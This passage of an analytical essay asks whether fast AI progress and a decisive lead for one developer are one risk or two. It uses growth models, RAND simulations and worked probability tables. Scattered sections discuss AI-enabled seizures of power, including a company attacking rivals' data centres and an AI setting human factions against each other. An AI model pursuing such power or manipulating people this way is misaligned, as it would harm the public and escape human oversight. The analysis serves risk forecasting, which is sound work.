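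The United States did not use its early nuclear lead to attack the Soviet Union. Pimpale says that several senior American officers favoured a preventive war, but the idea never got beyond a strategy exercise, and Eisenhower recoiled at the number of people it would kill. It is also unclear whether an attack would have worked. A commenter on Grace's guide pointed out that the Soviet Union had already survived losing much of its territory and army, and most of its manufacturing, to Germany in 1941–42. Grace added that even if the United States could have dominated the world, the small group that built the bomb would have found it hard to do so themselves. An AI developer would be in a similar position, unless its AI could replace the soldiers and officials whose cooperation it would otherwise need.

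The parallel may make AI look safer than it is. Eisenhower objected to the slaughter, but *My Takeaways From AI 2027* suggests that superintelligence might make bloodless regime change possible. A leader with that option would have less reason to hold back, and its rivals would have more reason to strike first.

### When AI improves mainly at AI research

Cunningham and colleagues drop the assumption, made so far, that a tenfold lead in software is a tenfold lead in everything AI can do. They distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad capabilities, which matter in the rest of the economy. Only the narrow ones feed back into AI research, so software could improve faster and faster without AI getting much better at running a factory or negotiating a treaty.

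They think narrow acceleration is more likely than broad acceleration in the near term. Narrow acceleration would probably be concentrated in work that a computer can check, such as mathematics, games and software development. AI might then solve long-standing mathematical problems and find new materials while progressing slowly in messier fields.

The link between the two kinds of capability can be written as an equation. Let ε be the percentage improvement in broad capabilities from a 1% improvement in software efficiency:

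growth rate of broad capabilities = ε × growth rate of A

If ε is constant, broad capabilities accelerate whenever software does. If ε falls as software improves, broad capabilities accelerate only if the growth rate of software rises by a larger proportion than ε falls. In the aggressive example, ε would have to fall by more than 30% with each doubling of software to stop broad capabilities from accelerating. At Davidson and Houlden's central values, a fall of just over 3% per doubling would be enough. A weak software explosion could therefore easily fail to accelerate broad capabilities.

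A low ε also shrinks the lead in broad capabilities. In the aggressive example, the leader is at most 36 times ahead in software. That puts it 6 times ahead in broad capabilities if ε is 0.5 throughout, and 1.4 times ahead if ε is 0.1.

Nobody has measured ε for the abilities that would matter in a struggle for power. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect of software on overall AI capability has been roughly constant, because scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen steadily with each multiplication of training compute. But those scores come from benchmarks, which favour tasks with easily marked answers, so they are poor evidence about whether AI is getting better at planning a military campaign or holding a coalition together.

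Narrow capabilities could still be dangerous. Breaking into a computer system resembles the tasks at which Cunningham and colleagues expect rapid progress, because an attacker can practise on a copy and see at once whether the attack works. They suggest that a narrow system might discover how to make AI learn from far fewer examples, which could quickly turn narrow progress into broad progress. According to *Superintelligence 8*, a later instalment of Grace's guide, Bostrom thought that strength in only a few areas might be enough to shape the long-term future. But that conclusion applies to an agent with no opponents, not to a developer racing against several others.

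### Would institutions slow the leader down?

Broad capabilities would also take time to affect the world. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) consider AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. But they argue that people and organisations change slowly, and that this will limit the pace of AI's effects more than the rate of AI progress will. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but each drug must then go through clinical trials that take years. They want to find out whether testing can be made faster, which would require new methods and regulatory changes as well as better AI. In an earlier essay, *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argued that in fields where mistakes are dangerous, use lags decades behind invention.

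Kapoor and colleagues also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks that are easy to check and on open-ended ones. When they had leading AI agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the resulting papers. Kapoor and colleagues expect highly capable models to remain widely available, in which case the leader's rivals would have much of the same technology.

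If they are right, most of the economic and military value of a three-month lead would arrive after the lead had ended. A developer whose AI designed a better missile would still need people to build it, test it and train crews to use it.

Seizing power may need much less cooperation than curing a disease. A new drug has to pass through laboratories, regulators and hospitals, whereas a small team could launch a cyberattack without anyone's approval. Slow institutions might even make seizing power easier. Cunningham and colleagues warn that rapid technological change could give political elites a temporary surge of power, which they could use to capture institutions that had not yet adapted.

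The Spanish conquests in the Americas partly support this reply. A few hundred Spaniards overthrew the Aztec empire, and another small force overthrew the Inca. Commenters on Grace's guide disagreed about how much technology contributed, because the Spaniards also took rulers hostage, recruited large numbers of local allies and brought diseases to which the inhabitants had no immunity. Kokotajlo replied that an AI could use allies too, by setting human factions against each other or advising one of them. But this takes political skill, a broad capability that might not accelerate with AI research.

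Some uses of a lead therefore depend on institutions much more than others. Disabling a rival's data centres requires mainly technical skill. Governing a country requires officials and soldiers to obey, and persuading them could take longer than the lead lasts. A head of government, who already commands both, would have less persuading to do than the head of a company. If the technical work is easier than securing obedience, a developer with a lead of only a few months would probably do better to attack its rivals' ability to catch up than to try to take control of a country.

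A company would find even that risky. Pimpale observes that states can gain influence by openly threatening to use a weapon, as nuclear powers do. A private company with a secret drone swarm can't make such threats, because the swarm is useful only until the government finds out about it. The company would have to attack before it was discovered and leave the government unable to respond.

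## Are fast progress and a decisive lead one risk factor or two?

Fast progress and a decisive lead are different events, because an AI developer could complete years' worth of research quickly and still be unable to overpower a rival or defy a government. They could still count as one risk factor if a software intelligence explosion caused both. In that case, evidence about speed would not improve a forecast of the lead once the forecaster knew whether an explosion would happen.

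### The test for a common cause

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach turned this idea into a test in 1956. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach’s Common Cause Principle* explains, he started from two simultaneous events that happen together more often than chance would predict. If neither causes the other, some earlier event should make each of them more likely and also account for the whole link between them. With F for fast progress, D for a decisive lead and X for a software explosion, the test is:

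P(F and D, given X) = P(F, given X) × P(D, given X)

The same equation must also hold when X doesn't happen. X then "screens off" F from D, in Reichenbach's terms. Heating bills and broken hips roughly fit this pattern, because among equally cold winters the bills don't help predict the fractures.

The supplement *Common Confusions Involving the Common Cause Principle* points out that some common causes fail the test and some things that pass it are not common causes. But if a software intelligence explosion fails the test, fast progress and a decisive lead must have some further connection that a forecaster would need to know about.

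### An example with invented numbers

Suppose, using made-up numbers, that the chance of a software explosion is 50%. If one happens, the chance of fast progress is 80% and the chance of a decisive lead is 50%. If there is no explosion, each has a 10% chance. Suppose also that the explosion passes Reichenbach's test.

| | Decisive lead | No decisive lead | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast progress | 20.5% | 24.5% | 45% |
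| No fast progress | 9.5% | 45.5% | 55% |
| Total | 30% | 70% | 100% |

The chance of fast progress is 45%, and the chance of a decisive lead is 30%. The chance of both is 20.5%, about one and a half times the 13.5% it would be if the two outcomes were unrelated. Learning that progress was fast would raise the chance of a decisive lead from 30% to 46%, because fast progress usually means that an explosion is under way.

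The chance of fast progress, a decisive lead, or both is 54.5%. It would be 61.5% if the two were independent, and 45% if a decisive lead never happened without fast progress. So in this example, a forecaster who treats them as two independent risks counts some of the danger twice, while one who treats them as a single risk leaves some out.

The gap between 20.5% and 13.5% has a simple formula. If p is the chance of an explosion:

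extra chance of both = p × (1 − p) × (rise in F due to X) × (rise in D due to X)

Here that is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.4, or 7 percentage points. The link disappears if an explosion is certain or impossible, because there is then no shared uncertainty. It also disappears if an explosion has no effect on one of the two outcomes.

Copying can produce something close to that last case. Suppose rivals copy so well that an explosion gives one developer a decisive lead only 15% of the time, instead of 50%. The chance of both outcomes then falls to 6.5%, close to the 5.6% we get by multiplying their separate chances. Fast progress is as likely as before, but it is now barely evidence of a decisive lead.

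### Why a software explosion fails the test

The growth law implies that a stronger explosion both moves faster and magnifies a head start more. Suppose, for example, that half of all explosions are strong and half are weak. In this example, strong ones always bring fast progress and give one developer a decisive lead 80% of the time. Weak ones bring fast progress 60% of the time and a decisive lead 20% of the time.

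Averaged over all explosions, the chance of fast progress is still 80% and the chance of a decisive lead is still 50%. But even when a forecaster knows that an explosion is happening, its speed is now evidence about whether there will be a decisive lead. The chance of one rises from 50% to 57.5% if the explosion is fast and drops to 20% if it isn't. The overall chance of getting both outcomes rises from 20.5% to 23.5%. A forecast based only on whether there will be an explosion therefore understates the link between them. The returns to research, r, are a better candidate for the common cause because they also determine how strong the explosion is.

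When a developer first automates its research, the jump in speed can open a large lead whatever the value of r. In that case, fast progress causes the lead rather than only sharing a cause with it.

Competition may make fast progress and a decisive lead less likely to occur together. Two developers in a close race have reason to spend heavily and avoid pauses, which speeds up progress while neither gets far ahead. A developer with a long lead can more easily slow down for safety work. A forecaster who looked only at research returns would miss this effect too, and would overestimate how often the two occur together.

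### Fast progress from better chips and more of them

Software is only one of three feedback loops that Davidson and colleagues describe. AI could also design better chips, and eventually AI and robots could build more chip factories. Each added loop gives a different type of explosion:

| Explosion | Work that AI automates | Main delay | Chance that progress accelerates | Room for improvement | Who would hold power |
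|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | AI research | Months, to train a new model | About 50% | 12 factors of ten | Owners of existing chips and algorithms, mostly American |
| AI-technology | AI and chip research | Many months, to make enough new chips | About 75% | 18 factors of ten | Also the chip industries of American allies |
| Full-stack | All of this, plus building and running chip factories | Years, to build the factories | About 90% | 23 factors of ten | Also owners of heavy industry, including in China and the Gulf states |

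These probabilities, which Davidson and colleagues call very rough, assume that AI has already automated the work in question and ignore regulation and war. The case for acceleration is stronger for hardware than for software because past returns were higher. Each doubling of chip research has produced roughly five doublings of computing power per dollar, though some of that gain came from inputs other than thinking. The argument for factories is simpler. If robots can build everything that goes into a robot, doubling the number of robots doubles how many they can build, and any improvement in their design pushes returns above 1.

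If software alone can sustain acceleration, software and hardware together can too. The table therefore implies about a 40% chance that progress eventually accelerates but needs better or more chips, which is nearly half of the cases in which it accelerates. Forecasters who expect power to concentrate in one company only during a software explosion should expect many of the scenarios with fast progress to lack that danger.

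In what Davidson and colleagues call the gradual scenario, a full-stack explosion starts at about the pace of 2020–2024 and takes a long time to become extremely fast, so governments and rivals would see it coming. In their bumpy scenario, software quickly improves about a thousandfold and then slows down, and hardware drives later progress. Rivals would then have years of slower progress in which to catch up.

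The rapid scenario is more worrying. In it, a software explosion improves AI at least a millionfold and shortens the delays in making chips, so the hardware loops start before progress has noticeably slowed. Whoever led the software explosion might then also control the hardware stage, and the wider supply chain would be a weaker safeguard.

A full-stack explosion could also concentrate power in a single country. Davidson and colleagues suggest that it might favour authoritarian governments, which can expand industry quickly and keep savings high. A large country with its own mines, power stations and chip factories could end up far ahead of other countries, even if none of its AI developers were far ahead of their rivals.

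### Fast progress paid for by revenue

Better AI brings in more revenue, which developers can spend on chips to improve AI further. Cunningham and colleagues include this loop in their test for self-sustaining acceleration. AI progress accelerates if the effects of three channels add up to more than 1: better AI doing research, extra revenue spent on chips and data for training, and extra revenue spent on chips for research.

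In their rough calibration, the first channel comes to a little under 0.6. The other two would therefore have to supply just over 0.4. Cunningham and colleagues don't estimate them, but their other figures allow a rough calculation. Let y be the percentage by which one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raises an AI company's budget. If training data is left out and chips take two thirds of research spending, the condition is approximately:

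0.6 + 6.5y + (2/3 × 6.5y) > 1

This holds if y is above about 4%. If AI adds less to research than the calibration assumes, so that the first channel is only 0.2, y has to be above about 7%.

AI companies' revenue has roughly tripled each year, while the highest score on the index has risen by 14 points a year. If better models caused all of that growth, each point would raise revenue by about 8%. They probably caused only part of it, since many customers are still learning to use existing models. Investors also pay for most of the companies' spending, and the calculation assumes that there are always more chips to buy. Still, it suggests that revenue could matter as much as AI's help with research. If so, progress might accelerate without a software explosion, though probably more slowly than with one, because chips take time to make.

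Reinvested revenue is a second possible common cause of fast progress and a decisive lead. It can widen the lead as well as speed up progress if most of it goes to the company with the best model. If AI instead makes the whole economy richer and investors fund many developers, progress speeds up for all of them.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* models the whole economy, where research in each sector also helps research in others. It finds that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if AI takes over new tasks quickly enough. This adds to the evidence that growth could explode, but the model has no competing developers, so it doesn't show whether one would gain a decisive lead.

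Trammell and Korinek, in a review of the economics of advanced AI, put even more weight on production. Fully automating production, so that machines could build more machines, would greatly raise economic growth by itself. Automating research would speed up the change but might not cause it alone. The philosopher William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse go further in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). They expect very rapid technological development even without a software feedback loop, and even if compute stops growing soon and algorithms improve more slowly. Both works are about growth or technology in general, which could speed up a great deal even if AI progress did not.

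### A lasting lead without an explosion

Sytsma uses RAND's model of two economic blocs to examine whether one bloc could pull away without an intelligence explosion. Sytsma defines a "decisive economic advantage" as a lead that reinforces itself until the follower has no realistic way to restore the balance in time. The advantage is in income, and Sytsma leaves open whether it would bring military or political dominance.

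Two feedback loops can lead to this point without an intelligence explosion. In the first, which Sytsma calls the "development flywheel", better AI leads to wider use, which leads to better AI. In the second, called the "hardware moat", extra income buys more hardware.

One of Sytsma's illustrations uses assumptions that are unfavorable to the leader. The leader's head start lasts only six months, its AI workers are no more productive than people, and its advantages in quality, use and hardware would each fade by about 18% a year on its own. The income gap still becomes very large over 20 years, because each advantage adds to the others faster than it fades.

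To see how often this happens, Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with randomly drawn inputs. Head starts lasted 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, and investment responded either quickly or slowly to higher productivity. A run counted as extreme if the ratio of the leader's income to the follower's grew 100-fold within 20 years. That requires the leader's income to grow about 26 percentage points faster each year.

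In about a fifth of the runs, copying and other forces gradually eliminated the lead, while in the rest the lead was self-reinforcing. The length of the head start had almost no effect on which of these happened, but it did affect how large the gap became. With fast investment, the gap became extreme in 46% of runs after a three-month head start and in 62% after a two-year one.

Sytsma reports that 96% of the extreme runs involved an intelligence explosion. It is more useful to know how often runs with and without an explosion became extreme. The inputs were drawn evenly from a range in which five eighths of the values meant an explosion, which gives approximately:

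| | With an explosion | Without an explosion |
|---|---|---|
| Number of runs | 2,500 | 1,500 |
| Extreme runs | 1,942 | 82 |
| Share that became extreme | 78% | 5% |
| Median time to a 100-fold gap | 10 years | 14.5 years |

Of the 82 extreme runs without an explosion, 80 came from the hardware moat and 2 from the flywheel. A flywheel usually runs short of chips as AI use expands, and investment in hardware then determines which developer pulls ahead.

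In these figures, extreme dominance is about 14 times as likely when there is an explosion. This is weaker evidence for a common cause than it seems, because a run counts as an explosion only if self-improvement outpaces copying. The comparison therefore leaves out the case that matters most here, in which AI progress explodes and rivals keep up.

The 96% also depends on how many of the runs had explosions. If explosions had occurred in a tenth of the runs instead of five eighths, with everything else the same, the 96% would have been about 61%. Sytsma chose wide ranges because hardly any evidence exists for several of the inputs, so none of these percentages is a forecast.

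Smaller lasting leads depend much less on an explosion. The lead fed on itself in about 650 of the runs without an explosion, or over two fifths of them, but few of these leads became extreme. Among all the runs in which a lead fed on itself but stayed below 100-fold, the leader was only about 1.3 times as rich on average after 20 years. An explosion therefore affects the size of a lead more than whether it lasts.

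### Speed and copying in RAND's numbers

Sytsma's upper limit for an explosion shows how speed and copying combine. It assumes that automation makes the leader's software improve four times as fast, that half of software progress matters for the quality of a bloc's technology, and that a quarter of the speed-up survives copying. Software has been improving at a continuous rate of about 1.4 a year, so the gap opens at this rate:

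0.25 × 0.5 × (4 − 1) × 1.4 = about 0.5 a year

If only an eighth of the speed-up remained after copying, the result would be half as large, and if none remained, it would be zero, however fast the leader went. Speed and copying are independent factors in this calculation.

The simulations then use the 0.5 in a way that exaggerates large gaps. In the calculation, the leader pulls away by a factor of about 1.7 a year, whatever the current gap. In the model's equations, 0.5 is the rate at which the gap compounds, so the leader pulls away faster when the gap is larger. A leader that was 10% ahead in technology would pull away by only about 5% a year, while one that was 100-fold ahead would pull away about tenfold a year. Acceleration could produce a pattern like this, but a one-off jump in speed would not. Runs with explosions therefore probably become extreme too often.

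In the model, the follower can also act against the leader once the leader is five times as rich. Under the most forceful policy, the follower restricts the leader's access to advanced chips, disrupts its supply chains and slows its research. This prevented a 100-fold gap in 93% of the extreme runs without an explosion but in only 12% of those with one. Acting earlier helped in both cases. A follower would therefore need to know why it was falling behind, not only how far, because treating every lead as the product of an explosion could cause it to give up when acting could still work.

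In a summary of the report, Sytsma adds that matching a rival's best model may not be enough. The Chinese developer DeepSeek seemed to do this in January 2025, but an efficient model doesn't give a country more data centres or get more of its companies to use AI. By the same reasoning, a country with many chips and widespread use could get ahead without having the best model.

This is good evidence that a lasting lead doesn't require a software explosion, but it applies more to countries than to companies. The model has only two blocs, no alliances and no role for armies. An American company's domestic competitors would benefit from the same hardware moat. The moat also took more than a decade to produce extreme dominance in a typical run, so rivals and governments would have much more warning than if a lead opened in months.

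### Which findings would move which forecast?

If speed and lead were really one risk factor, any finding that changed the forecast of one would change the other to match. The invented numbers show how far from true that could be:

| What the forecaster learns | Explosion | Fast progress | Decisive lead | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 50% | 45% | 30% | 20.5% |
| Software efficiency is improving faster than expected | 70% | 59% | 38% | 28.3% |
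| Rivals copy very quickly | 50% | 45% | 12.5% | 6.5% |
| Both of these | 70% | 59% | 13.5% | 8.7% |

Faster efficiency growth raises the forecast chances of both fast AI progress and a decisive lead if copying is weak. If copying is strong, faster growth still makes fast progress much more likely but adds only one percentage point to the chance of a decisive lead.

Some real measurements should change the forecasts of both fast progress and a decisive lead. The most valuable is probably the growth of software efficiency, which accounts for more of the uncertainty in Tadepalli's model than all the other inputs combined. Another useful measurement is the share of research spending that goes to running AI researchers.

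The elasticity of substitution between labour and experiments, σ, also affects both forecasts, but not equally. If σ turned out to be low, the forecast of fast progress should fall by more than the forecast of a decisive lead, because a developer could still keep a lead by owning more chips.

Other measurements mainly concern the lead, such as how many months rivals need to reproduce a new method, how much a model learns from a competitor's answers, how long companies keep their best models to themselves, and how evenly chips are divided among developers. Any of these could show whether copying is fast enough to stop the gap from widening, with little effect on the forecast of speed.

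Secrecy may also slow the field's progress a little, because developers that hide their discoveries can't build on one another's work. If so, evidence that companies had become much more secretive would be a reason to expect a larger lead but slightly slower progress. If fast progress and a decisive lead were a single risk factor, the same evidence would make both more likely or both less likely.
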